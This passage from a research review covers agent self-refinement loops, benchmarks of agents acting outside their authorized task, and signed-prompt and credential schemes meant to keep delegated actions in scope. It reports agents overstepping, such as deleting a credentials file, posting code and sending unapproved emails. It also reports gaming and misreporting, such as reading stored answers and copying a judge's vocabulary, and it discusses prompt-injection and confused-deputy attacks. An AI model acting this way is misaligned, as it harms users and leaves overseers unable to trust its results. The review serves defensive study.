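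The wrong feedback here came from tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well newer models judge themselves. *RefineBench* (2025) tests this. When models had to find the faults in their own answers over several turns, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%. When the researchers told models what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third turn. The second condition is much easier because the model only has to follow instructions, but the gap agrees with Madaan and colleagues' maths result from two years earlier that finding the error was harder than repairing it.

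Some models get worse as they refine their own answers, even without misleading feedback. Cheng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b refine its answers repeatedly, and its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote among independent answers from the same model became more accurate as the number of answers grew. They chose this model because it was among the worst affected. In contrast, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that an explicit self-critique step helped in most settings. With it, the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65.0% to 67.5% on one benchmark and from 44.9% to 47.2% on another, and further rounds kept fixing wrong answers without spoiling many right ones. So self-refinement doesn't always do damage, but the gains are small when the model has no outside information.

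### A separate judge

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to designing agent loops, warns against the "self-approving loop", in which the same model produces and grades the work, and recommends separating the two roles. However, a different model can still wrongly approve the work if it sees the same persuasive answer.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows this in a training experiment, where the pressure on the judge is stronger than in a prompt loop. The researchers trained a Gemma-3-12B model on school maths problems, using the model's own verdict on its answers as the reward. In the first of five runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. The judge became easier to satisfy in three of the five runs, and accuracy hardly moved in any of them. A judge from another model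 family, Qwen3-4B, accepted 34.5% of the wrong answers that the first run's model gave before training and 61.7% of those it gave afterwards.

Another copy of Qwen3-4B, which worked out each problem before seeing the answer, accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. With this "blind-solve" check as the reward, the score stayed within one problem of the true accuracy. This kept the loop from reporting false progress, but the model didn't get better at maths.

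This fits the essay experiment, in which the same model gave sounder scores when it had not seen the earlier drafts and feedback. What the judge has already read seems to matter at least as much as which model it is. A judge can work out a sum for itself, but a blind solution isn't possible for many tasks, such as summarizing a quarter's sales, because there are many good ways to do them.

### Tests, compilers and other outside checks

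An outside check gives the model information it didn't have, and if the check is sound, the model can keep improving its output for many rounds. Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to revise its programs. When they used correct tests, it solved 26.8% of a set of recent programming problems at its first attempt, 34.9% after three revisions and 38.5% by the end of the run. *Instruct-of-Reflection* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 changed fewer correct maths answers to wrong ones when it had external feedback than when it corrected itself without any. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that almost all the new systems it covers now base their criticism on an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a fact.

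But a model can also game a mechanical check that measures only part of what the user wants. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared two ways of improving code quality on four models. In the first, the model repeatedly revised its program in response to a static analyzer (a tool that flags likely problems without running the code). In the second, called best-of-n, the model wrote several independent programs and the one that scored best was kept. At the same number of model calls, the analyzer loop beat best-of-n only on the number of issues that its own analyzer reported, and a separate judge rated the loop's code lower on every model. On one benchmark, the loop cut the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though the revised programs had to pass the public tests. Problems from programming contests held after the models' training showed no such loss, so Kadam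 attributes much of it to the benchmark, which the models had probably seen before.

Best-of-n also matched or beat ordinary self-refinement in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures it wasn't optimizing. Part of the early gains that Madaan and colleagues reported may therefore have come from the extra model calls rather than the criticism, since they compared several rounds of refinement with a single first draft.

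The software around a check can also fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop meant to improve a judge's instructions. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop kept any rewrite of the instructions that brought the ratings closer to the reference scores, which came partly from human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without ratings, and the harness silently recorded a 3 for everything. Those 3s were closer to the experts' average than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the empty instructions.

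In the same set of systems, agents with a true pass rate of 68% reached 100% by reading stored answers. Another rewritten prompt raised a judge's approval of the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. These are one engineer's reports from small test sets, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. But the damage can spread far, because a flawed rewrite of a stored prompt affects every later run that uses it.

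Wahi's remedy is to reject any change that fails a simple mechanical check, even if a model judges the change sensible. The system also tests each change on cases the writer has never seen, and it includes some cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. This is a good arrangement where such checks exist, but it depends on somebody deciding beforehand what must not change. In an agent's run, that would include the limits of the declared task.

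### Fewer rounds, and a rubric that stays put

Stopping early costs less than one might expect. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality levelled off after about three rounds, much as it did in Self-Refine. The judge also becomes less reliable at the point where it has to decide whether to stop. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that a judge's choices between two versions were completely consistent at first but became closer to guesses as the differences shrank. A fixed limit of two or three rounds therefore gives up little quality and avoids the rounds in which the score means least. (A loop that has no working limit at all is a separate problem.)

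Another proposal is to let the model repair the rubric. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited loopholes in flawed instructions 50–70% of the time. The researchers then had the model criticize its own output and rewrite the instructions to close the loophole, which typically reduced the problem by over 90%. But this lets the model edit the standard used to judge its work. The new rubric is probably closer to what the user meant when the flaw is obvious, but when it isn't, the model may replace the user's task with a different one, as Chen and colleagues' models did. The rewritten rubric is a derived prompt that governs every later round, so it is one of the few texts in a refinement loop that a person should read before the loop continues.

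## How often do agents act outside the task they were given?

Current agents take an action the user did not authorize in roughly one run in five when researchers design the task to encourage such actions. The rate varies widely with the agent, the wording of the request and the definition of an out-of-scope action, and it is a poor estimate of how often this happens in daily use. This research is also very new, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper on measuring scope creep.

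### AuthorizationBench

The one-in-five figure comes from AuthorizationBench, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, drawn from social media, forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would be out of scope. They turned these cases into 44 tasks, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

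In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues count this run as both completed and out of scope, because the user had not authorized the agent to post.

The test environment doesn't block the out-of-scope action, and every task can be completed without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't otherwise watch what it does. The researchers ran each task once in each of 24 configurations, which combined three harnesses, two levels of reasoning effort and four models: GLM 5.3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged whether each of the 6,864 runs contained a listed out-of-scope action. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's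 verdicts, and 97 of the labels matched.

Agents acted out of scope in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate (10.5%) and GLM 5.3 the highest (26.6%), both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. Average rates varied more across models (15.4% to 23.7%) than across harnesses (18.1% to 19.7%).

**Task success.** Agents overstepped their task's scope about as often when they completed the task as when they didn't. They did so in 19.1% of the 6,327 completed runs and 19.7% of the 537 others (106 runs). GLM 5.3 overstepped most often, even though it completed about 95% of its tasks. In one unsuccessful run, Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there before it ran out of steps.

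The overall rate of acting outside the task was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, but two models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the three harnesses, though none of the 12 combinations of model and harness showed a significant change on its own. More reasoning can help an agent notice a limit, but presumably it can also help the agent justify ignoring one.

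Each of the 286 tasks puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. Most of this pressure is ordinary: the request doesn't specify how far to go, an expired instruction still seems to apply, or the permitted route takes more steps than a shortcut. In 118 of the tasks, someone has planted an instruction to overstep or a forged policy that seems to allow it. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 matched pairs of tasks and found that agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions. All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure.

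One likely reason is that a planted command resembles the attacks that developers train models to resist, while an awkward procedure or a vague request doesn't. The result applies only to the planted texts in this benchmark, and an attacker who could keep revising a message might succeed more often. But it suggests that protecting agents against attackers would still leave many cases in which they act outside their task.

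Agents didn't clearly overstep less often when doing so would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss. In 91 matched pairs, the rate of overstepping was 17.9% with direct harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why 19.2% is not a rate for daily use

Agents probably overstep on ordinary jobs less often than the one in five that Zhang and colleagues' wording suggests. Every original task comes from a case where an agent overstepped, and every task includes a pressure to do so again. Most everyday requests, such as fixing a typo or looking up a date, include no comparable pressure. The cases also came from public English-language sources, so they reflect what people noticed and thought worth reporting.

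Two features of the test could make the rate too low. The judge looked only for the actions listed for each task, so an agent that overstepped in an unexpected way counted as staying within scope. The runs were also short, with a limit of 35 turns or five minutes. However, the choice of tasks makes the rate higher than it would be in ordinary use, and this probably matters more than the other two features.

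The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, giving 720 combinations of task and agent. In 175 of these (24.3%), the agent overstepped at least once in three tries. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the expected share would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)³ ≈ 47%.

Agents may have overstepped at a somewhat different rate on the 30 tasks than on the full set, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Some agents seem to overstep repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others. A trial run in which an agent stays within its task is therefore better evidence about how it will behave on the same task than on a new one.

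### Coding agents that do too much

Asking an agent to tidy up a folder is a good test of whether it stays within its task, since users rarely list what to keep. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old file that holds the only copy of a company's database credentials. When casually asked to clean up, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model deleted everything. A benchmark that measured only task success would have counted this as a complete success, because the junk files were gone.

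Qu and colleagues built 500 such scenarios and ran them on 15 combinations of agent product and model, for about 7,500 runs. Fixed rules, rather than a model, decided whether an agent had overstepped. Across all 15 combinations the average rate was 10.8%. The researchers tested three of the models in all four products:

| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
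| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model could have one of the lowest or one of the highest rates of overstepping, depending on the software around it. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other products, so its low rates didn't come from doing less work.

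Some of the higher rates are probably inflated. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that the rules had caught every real overstep, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which a file can change after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. That type was among the five most common kinds of overstep in nearly every combination with a rate of at least 5%.

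Qu and colleagues also wrote 76 scenarios and ran each in Claude Code with and without a prompt section stating what the user had agreed to. Removing the section raised the rate of actions outside the task from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6.

They treat this as a measurement problem, because a benchmark that states the limits tests whether an agent can follow them, not whether it can infer what the user wants. For users, the same result is good news, because the agents mostly kept to written limits. The size of the benefit is uncertain, however. The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in the main set of scenarios, which also varied several other features. Results from the smaller set were also unstable. Without the consent section, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with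 another.

**Harder scenarios.** *SNARE* (2026) generates scenarios that adapt to draw out overeager behaviour, and reports it in 19.51% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs. In one scenario, a user asks only to move a database to a new format, and all four agents tested leak production credentials. The overall rate is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% only by coincidence, because a method that searches for failures can raise its rate by searching harder. *SNARE* also isn't independent support for Qu and colleagues' results, since both papers' corresponding authors work at Quantstamp.

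**Unclear targets.** *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines which kind of vagueness leads coding agents to make mistakes. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, all based on real incidents. Each family keeps the safe action the same but varies how clearly the request states the user's intention, how clearly it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers tested five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, and distinguished acting on the wrong target from doing more than the user asked.

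Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the target was unclear. Signs that a mistake could do wide damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour, and direct harm likewise made little difference in AuthorizationBench. The risk of agents doing too much was concentrated in the controls of running systems, where a mistake can interrupt a service people are using.

### When a colleague asks for something extra

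An agent can also exceed its task when a user lets it handle another person's requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this without an attacker in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. In one of their 300 scenarios, a manager tells the agent to create and update tasks whenever a colleague, Lena, asks. After several such requests, Lena asks the agent to mark a task as high priority, which the manager hadn't mentioned. The agent should check with the manager, and the researchers counted any tool call at this point as an overstep.

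They gave the agent either no history or a record of one, three, five or ten earlier requests, all within scope and all handled correctly. One might expect a string of approved actions to make the agent more permissive, and the instructions for generating the scenarios assume exactly that. The opposite happened:

| Model | Overstepped without history | Overstepped with history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
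| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests with or without a history, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to act. The earlier examples seem to have shown them what the manager meant.

So a longer run doesn't necessarily make an agent interpret its task more loosely. But the researchers wrote this history themselves and made every step correct, so the experiment doesn't test a history that contains an action outside the task. Such an action could act as a precedent, much as planted errors did in Sinha and colleagues' sums.

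Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian separately tested what happens when an agent receives a permitted and a forbidden request together. In one of 100 scenarios, a paralegal asks a company lawyer's agent to update the status of a case and to tell an outside law firm that some contract language is acceptable. The lawyer has allowed the agent to handle status updates but has not approved any message to the outside firm.

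GPT-5.2 sent an outside email in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This drop agrees with Qu and colleagues' test of the consent section, although the two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models. Stating a limit works well, at least until compaction or delegation removes it from the prompt.

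### Reported incidents

Public records of AI failures include real cases of agents overstepping their tasks, but they can't show how often this happens. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged as agentic, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and checking the rest against their sources, they had 695 incidents, which they sorted into 12 kinds of failure. One incident could belong to several kinds.

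They classed 44 incidents (6.3%) as overextended authority, in which permission given for one purpose carried over into later activities. These are different from the 44 cases behind AuthorizationBench. In one incident, Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private or deleted them.

In a much larger group of 261 incidents (37.6%), an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. This group is closer to what the benchmarks measure. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. But the group also includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot. That is a serious failure, though few people would call it an agent exceeding its permissions.

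Both percentages are shares of reported failures. The collections don't record how many runs went well, and they leave out any overstep that nobody reported. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had excluded and found that 23 belonged in the study, which implies about 230 missed incidents overall. They warn that their counts don't show how common each failure is in use.

### What counts as out of scope

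Some of the differences between these rates come from the definitions.

| Study | What counts as an overstep | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An action listed in advance as out of scope for that task | 19.2% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | An unauthorized action that changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place | 10.8% of runs on average |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, delegation test | Any tool call in response to an out-of-scope request | 30–36% without history, 7–25% with it |
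| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, mixed requests | An unapproved email to an outside address | 6–65% without a stated limit, 0–12% with one |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Going beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task | 37.6% of reported incidents |

In the sales example, Zhang and colleagues' judge would count the twelve discount emails only if somebody had listed them beforehand. Under Qu and colleagues' definition, reading the customer accounts would count only if the accounts were on the list of sensitive places. If the customers were pleased with their discounts, the episode would probably never appear in a public collection of incidents.

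Even with a written list, people can disagree about where a task ends. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human annotator considered the extra details out of scope, while the model acting as judge classified them as harmless context. Both readings are reasonable, so a small difference between two agents' rates may reflect the list as much as the agents' behavior.

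### How much of this is due to self-chaining?

In the benchmarks of whole runs, agents wrote many of their own later prompts, so their oversteps happened during self-chaining, but self-chaining may not have caused them. An agent can misread a vague request and delete the wrong file with its first tool call, before it has written a plan or a note to itself. A rate for the whole run counts such mistakes together with gradual oversteps like the one in the sales example.

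To separate them, researchers could run the same tasks with the same model and harness under three conditions. In the first, nobody would read the derived prompts. In the second, a reviewer would read each one before the harness sent it and correct any that went beyond the request. In the third, the harness would merely repeat the original request at each step, which would show how much of the benefit came from the reminder alone. None of the studies here makes this comparison.

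Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates of oversteps to its practice of asking before it continues, which would suggest that a pause for review prevents many of them. But they compared whole products, which also differ in their instructions and tools. Zhang and colleagues used OpenHands with newer models and different tasks and found no such advantage. Its rate was 18.1%, compared with 19.6% for Anthropic's harness.

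AuthorizationBench provides weaker evidence. The rate of acting outside the task was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the simulated user before finishing, compared with 21.6% in the rest. But the agents themselves decided when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference.

The benchmark's short runs are another limitation. Zhang and colleagues note that failures that emerge over days, or after long chains of delegation, may not appear within 35 turns. Compaction is also unlikely to remove a rule in a run that short, and one of the three harnesses didn't use compaction at all. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work how the rate changes with run length, which is the measurement most relevant to the goal-driven agents that now run for hours.

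## How can a derived prompt be held to the original task?

Agents mostly follow limits they can see in the prompt, but during a long run a summary or handover may omit them. One remedy is to store the limits where the model can't edit them. The harness attaches them to the first prompt as separate data, and every derived prompt inherits them regardless of its text. The model can still write a prompt that departs from the task, but that prompt gains no new permissions.

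Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) set out a scheme of this kind in *Protecting Context and Prompts*. They use ordinary code to check the model's proposed actions before they run, rather than trying to make the model itself trustworthy. They borrow this approach from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers wrapped unreliable hardware in a dependable checker.

### A signed record for every prompt

In this scheme a prompt is a record with five parts:

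P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ).

The text is what the model reads, the id identifies the prompt, the parent field points to the prompt it came from, and the policy lists what an agent may do under it. The last part, σ, is a digital signature. The agent's software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the other fields and signs it with the agent's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the text or the policy has changed.

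Each derived prompt also carries two links. One holds the id, text and signature of the prompt's parent, so a checker can follow the chain back one step at a time. The other holds the same three items for the root prompt, which keeps the user's own wording available however long the chain gets. Because each prompt's record stores only these two ancestors, it doesn't grow with the length of the run.

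In the sales example, a root link would have delivered the manager's request to the second agent along with prompt 4. The Hugging Face attack showed that an agent can have its original task and still depart from it. The scheme therefore also passes on the policy, which code can enforce even if the receiving agent ignores the request.

### Permissions that can only shrink

A policy has three parts, (A, D, C). A is the set of allowed resources, D is the set of denied resources, and C is a set of constraints such as "read-only" or "at most 100 requests". An action may go ahead only if its resource is in A and not in D, and the operation satisfies C.

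When an agent derives a new prompt, its software combines the parent's policy with the policies of the tool and the organization:

- A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org
- D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org
- C_child = the tightest of C_parent, C_tool and C_org

The first line allows only what all three allow, and the second denies everything that any of them denies. Rajagopalan and Rao also give a version that intersects the parent's policy with whatever the new prompt requests, so the prompt gets only the requested permissions that its parent also had.

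Permissions therefore never grow along a chain, because a parent prompt permits every action that a prompt derived from it permits. The action's resource must be in the child's allowed set, which contains only things from the parent's allowed set, and must not be in the child's denied set, which includes everything the parent denied. An operation that satisfies the child's tighter constraints also satisfies the parent's looser ones. The same argument applies at each earlier step back to the root, so a prompt 300 steps down the chain can't authorize anything that the root did not.

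Denials persist because the union only adds to the denied set. If the root denies a resource, every descendant denies it too.

This proof doesn't depend on the text of the prompt, so clever wording can't defeat it. It does depend on how the software combines the sets. Because they contain patterns such as `customer_db.reviews` or `*.credentials`, the software has to intersect what the patterns match, not the pattern strings themselves. There also isn't always a single "tightest" constraint. The lower of two request limits is tighter, but neither "office hours only" nor "European customers only" is tighter than the other, so a safe implementation would keep both. Rajagopalan and Rao give short proof sketches and leave the full algebra to a later version of the paper.

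### The sales run with inherited limits

Suppose the manager's request creates a root prompt whose policy allows the sales database and the reports folder, both read-only. During the run, the agent derives three more prompts:

| Prompt | Parent | Resources requested | Resources granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root: summarise last quarter's sales | None | `sales_db`, `reports` | `sales_db`, `reports` |
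| Find out why northern sales fell | Root | `reports/north`, web search | `reports/north` |
| Check the northern report against the database | The northern-sales prompt | `sales_db` | Nothing |
| List the customers who stopped buying | Root | `sales_db/customers` | `sales_db/customers` |

The northern-sales prompt loses web search because the root never allowed it. This applies even if the model had a good reason to look for outside causes, because a derived prompt cannot have a permission that the root lacks.

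The prompt for the database check gets no permissions, although the root prompt allowed use of the database. Its parent prompt was limited to the northern report, and a child prompt can't regain permissions that its parent dropped. To use the database again, the agent has to derive a new prompt directly from the root.

The agent does this for the list of lost customers, then reads every customer record in the database. The action passes every test because the customer table is part of `sales_db`, the agent only reads it, and the signatures are valid. But the manager wanted sales totals, and the policy named the whole database. The scheme would have blocked the request if the root had allowed only `sales_db/orders` or denied `sales_db/customers`.

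The twelve discount emails would still have failed, because the root doesn't allow email. If the manager had wanted the finished page by email, the root would have had to allow email, and the policy would also have needed to limit who could receive messages.

A very narrow root causes a different problem. If a competitor's price cut really did explain the fall in northern sales, the agent could not find this out without web search, and it has no way to widen its own permissions. It would need a new root prompt from someone with the authority to issue one. The person writing the policy therefore has to guess what the task will require before the agent has looked at any data. (Methods that generate the policy from the request try to make this easier.)

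### Depth limits and drift scores

Inherited limits don't prevent a run from wandering within its permissions, and the scheme has two weaker safeguards against that.

The first is a counter that adds one to a prompt's depth with each derivation, and the enforcement point rejects prompts beyond a maximum depth. Rajagopalan and Rao describe this as a heuristic against gradual drift and recommend no particular maximum. In the original sales run, with the root at depth zero, a maximum of three would have allowed prompts 2 to 4 and rejected prompt 5. It would also have rejected the fourth derived prompt of a harmless bug fix. A depth limit isn't an effective bound on a loop, because an agent that keeps returning to the root can derive a thousand prompts at depth one.

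The second safeguard is a drift score. An optional validator uses a language model or another trained model to compare the current operation with the text of the root prompt and score how far the meaning has moved, from 0 to 1. Rajagopalan and Rao treat the score as advisory, calling the model "a measurement tool, not a security boundary".

The paper also describes the score as deterministic, much like counting the letters that differ between two words. A deterministic score is always the same for the same two prompts, but it can still be wrong, and the paper reports no threshold or error rate. In an arguable case like prompt 3, the note about the fall in northern sales, a score of 0.4 wouldn't settle whether the prompt fits the original task.

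The drift score is weak, but it is the only part of the scheme that deals with meaning. In Stojanovska and colleagues' study, the orchestrator turned a question about a book into a search for a film. The executor needed the same permission for either search, so a policy check would have passed both.

### What the 100% detection claim rests on

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. This is weak evidence. They tested representative attacks from six categories, which they consider exhaustive, but don't say how many attacks they ran. They promise full details once the paper is accepted. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the implementation extends the MACAW platform.

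One of the six categories is rephrasing, in which "steal credentials" might become "locate authentication files for security audit". The paper lists the guarantee against this as cryptographic, but the defence keeps the root text and compares the new operation with it using the advisory drift score. Cryptography can protect the root text from changes, but it can't establish that two sentences mean the same thing.

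Another of the paper's examples unintentionally shows a weakness of matching names. An agent searches for "auth", lists a configuration folder and tries to read `cred.txt`. The root denies anything that matches `*credential*`, and the paper concludes that the system blocks the read. Under ordinary wildcard rules, the pattern would not block it, because `cred.txt` doesn't contain the word "credential". A password in a file called `meeting_notes.txt` would be even harder to catch. A short list of allowed resources protects better than a long list of denied names, because the enforcement point refuses anything not on the allowed list. But if that list includes the whole folder, only the denied names protect the files inside it.

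The signatures also don't prove that a prompt serves the user's task, only which agent issued it and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose a hidden instruction in a document tricks the model into writing a derived prompt to carry it out. The agent's software signs that prompt with the agent's own key, so it passes the signature check, and only the policy can stop the action. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent an agent from misusing its legitimate permissions.

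The proof assumes that every child's policy is the intersection described above, but the agent's own software derives and signs that policy. In the published pseudocode, the enforcement point verifies the signature on the tool call, combines the attached policy with the tool's and the organization's policies, and tests the resource against the resulting denied and allowed sets. A hostile agent therefore can't exceed the limits of the tool or the organization. However, the limits specific to the task exist only in the policy that the agent attached, and the pseudocode never compares this policy with the parent's. It also never tests the constraints, such as "read-only".

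A working system may well do both, and the paper describes verifying the parent's signature. But a valid signature on the parent doesn't show that the child's policy is narrower. Unless the enforcement point recomputes the intersection or otherwise checks it, the theorem covers only agents whose software follows the rule.

Even a perfect check can't stop an action that bypasses it, such as when the agent opens the database through a command line that the enforcement point doesn't cover. It also can't fix a bad policy. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy authoring the biggest limitation of their approach ("garbage in, garbage out"), though they say standard company rules, such as denying access to credentials, worked well in their tests.

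### Handing permissions to another agent

Policy inheritance is easiest when one company controls the harness, the agents and the tools. When an agent passes work to another company's agent, the tool at the end of the chain may receive only a credential, such as a key or token, and no information about the original request.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on this problem in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified a common failure they call authority drift. By the time an action reaches a tool, the permission behind it has become broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one originally granted. In the sales run, the second agent might have access to every customer account in the company, the database might log only that agent's name and not the manager's, and the credential might still work a week after the summary was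 finished.

Common credentials leave plenty of room for this, because each one establishes only part of what a tool would need to know:

| Credential | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The caller has the key | Who asked for the action, for what task, and until when |
| OAuth token (lets an app act for a user) | The app has a type of access, such as `email.send` | The task, the recipient and the content |
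| Token bound to a key | The caller also controls the matching key | Whether the action serves an authorized purpose |
| Workload identity | Which program is running | Which user and task it is working for |

One improvement is to narrow the credential at each handover. Macaroons, a type of token, allow this because the holder can add restrictions that only reduce what the token permits. Before starting the second agent, the first could restrict the token to the northern region's orders, this task, and the next ten minutes. The second agent could narrow it further for a third. This is the same shrinking rule as before, except that the credential itself carries the limits. Surapani and colleagues point out that the system checking the restrictions must be able to interpret them. A database can easily enforce a time limit, but it cannot enforce "only what a one-page summary needs".

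Permissions can also grow without a handover. If someone approves an agent to read a calendar and a developer later connects an email tool, the agent can do more than anyone approved, even though its code hasn't changed. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend a new approval, or a new scope, whenever an agent's tools change.

Combinations of permitted actions are a harder problem. An agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records without exceeding either permission. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit such combinations among the field's main unsolved problems. Rajagopalan and Rao suggest that their theorems show harmless operations can't add up to a forbidden outcome, but the proof covers only outcomes that require a denied resource. If the root allows both the records and the email tool, the theorems don't rule out the leak.

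### The same credential in two different requests

Narrow credentials can also fail when an agent holds several for different jobs. Suppose the second agent in the sales run also handles customer service and has a separate, valid credential for sending email. The manager's request didn't include sending email, but the agent can use that credential to email the discounts anyway.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. In the classic case, a compiler had permission to write to a protected system folder. A user without that permission told it to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the file.

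Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, argues that a system can't hold a derived prompt to the original task by checking the credential alone. An agent might work on Monday for a marketing manager who has ordered a discount mailing, and on Tuesday for a sales manager who wants a summary. On both days it presents the same credential and tries to send the discount email. A checker that receives only the credential and the action can't tell the two cases apart, so it must allow both emails or refuse both.

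In Gallo's notation, an action is a triple (o, r, ℓ), where o is the operation, r is the resource and ℓ is the lineage, meaning the chain of steps that led to the action. A check that ignores ℓ gives the same answer for a given o and r, whatever the lineage. Any check that allows Monday's email and refuses Tuesday's therefore has to use some information about the lineage.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it rules out some tempting solutions. For example, binding the credential to the agent's private key would stop a thief from using it, but it wouldn't help on Tuesday, because the agent is the rightful holder on both days.

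Gallo's solution is to have each step carry the permissions of the request that caused it. A step is valid only if evidence links it to the previous step of the same request and its permissions are a subset of the previous step's:

C_{i+1} ⊆ C_i.

On Tuesday the chain starts with permission to read sales data, so no later step can validly send email, even if the agent performing it holds an email credential. The starting permissions cover whatever the requester may cause, including actions the requester couldn't perform directly, so a customer can ask a payment service to move money without having direct access to the bank's systems.

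Gallo argues that no system can combine checks that ignore lineage, agents with permissions of their own, and protection against confused deputies. Gallo gives up the first. A system could instead give up the second by allowing agents only the permissions that come with the current request, but Gallo rejects this as impractical because real services need their own privileges. That seems right for a payment service, but it is less convincing for an agent that the harness starts for one subtask and shuts down a minute later, since such an agent may not need any standing permissions. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which a system issues a credential only when a specific action requires it.

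The signed prompt records fit Gallo's requirement, at least in principle, because they link each prompt to its parent and its root. But the enforcement point has to use those links when it makes a decision. Otherwise, Monday and Tuesday would be just as hard to tell apart.

A later paper, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026), sets two conditions for the guarantee to cover everything a request causes. Every action must pass through the check, and the system must attribute every action to the request that caused it. The second condition is harder for agents to meet because a request can have effects through stored data. An agent might write "offer lost customers a discount" in a shared file and finish its run. That night, a scheduled job with permission to send email reads the file and follows the note. The job starts a new chain with its own permissions, and there is no handover for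 a checker to observe.

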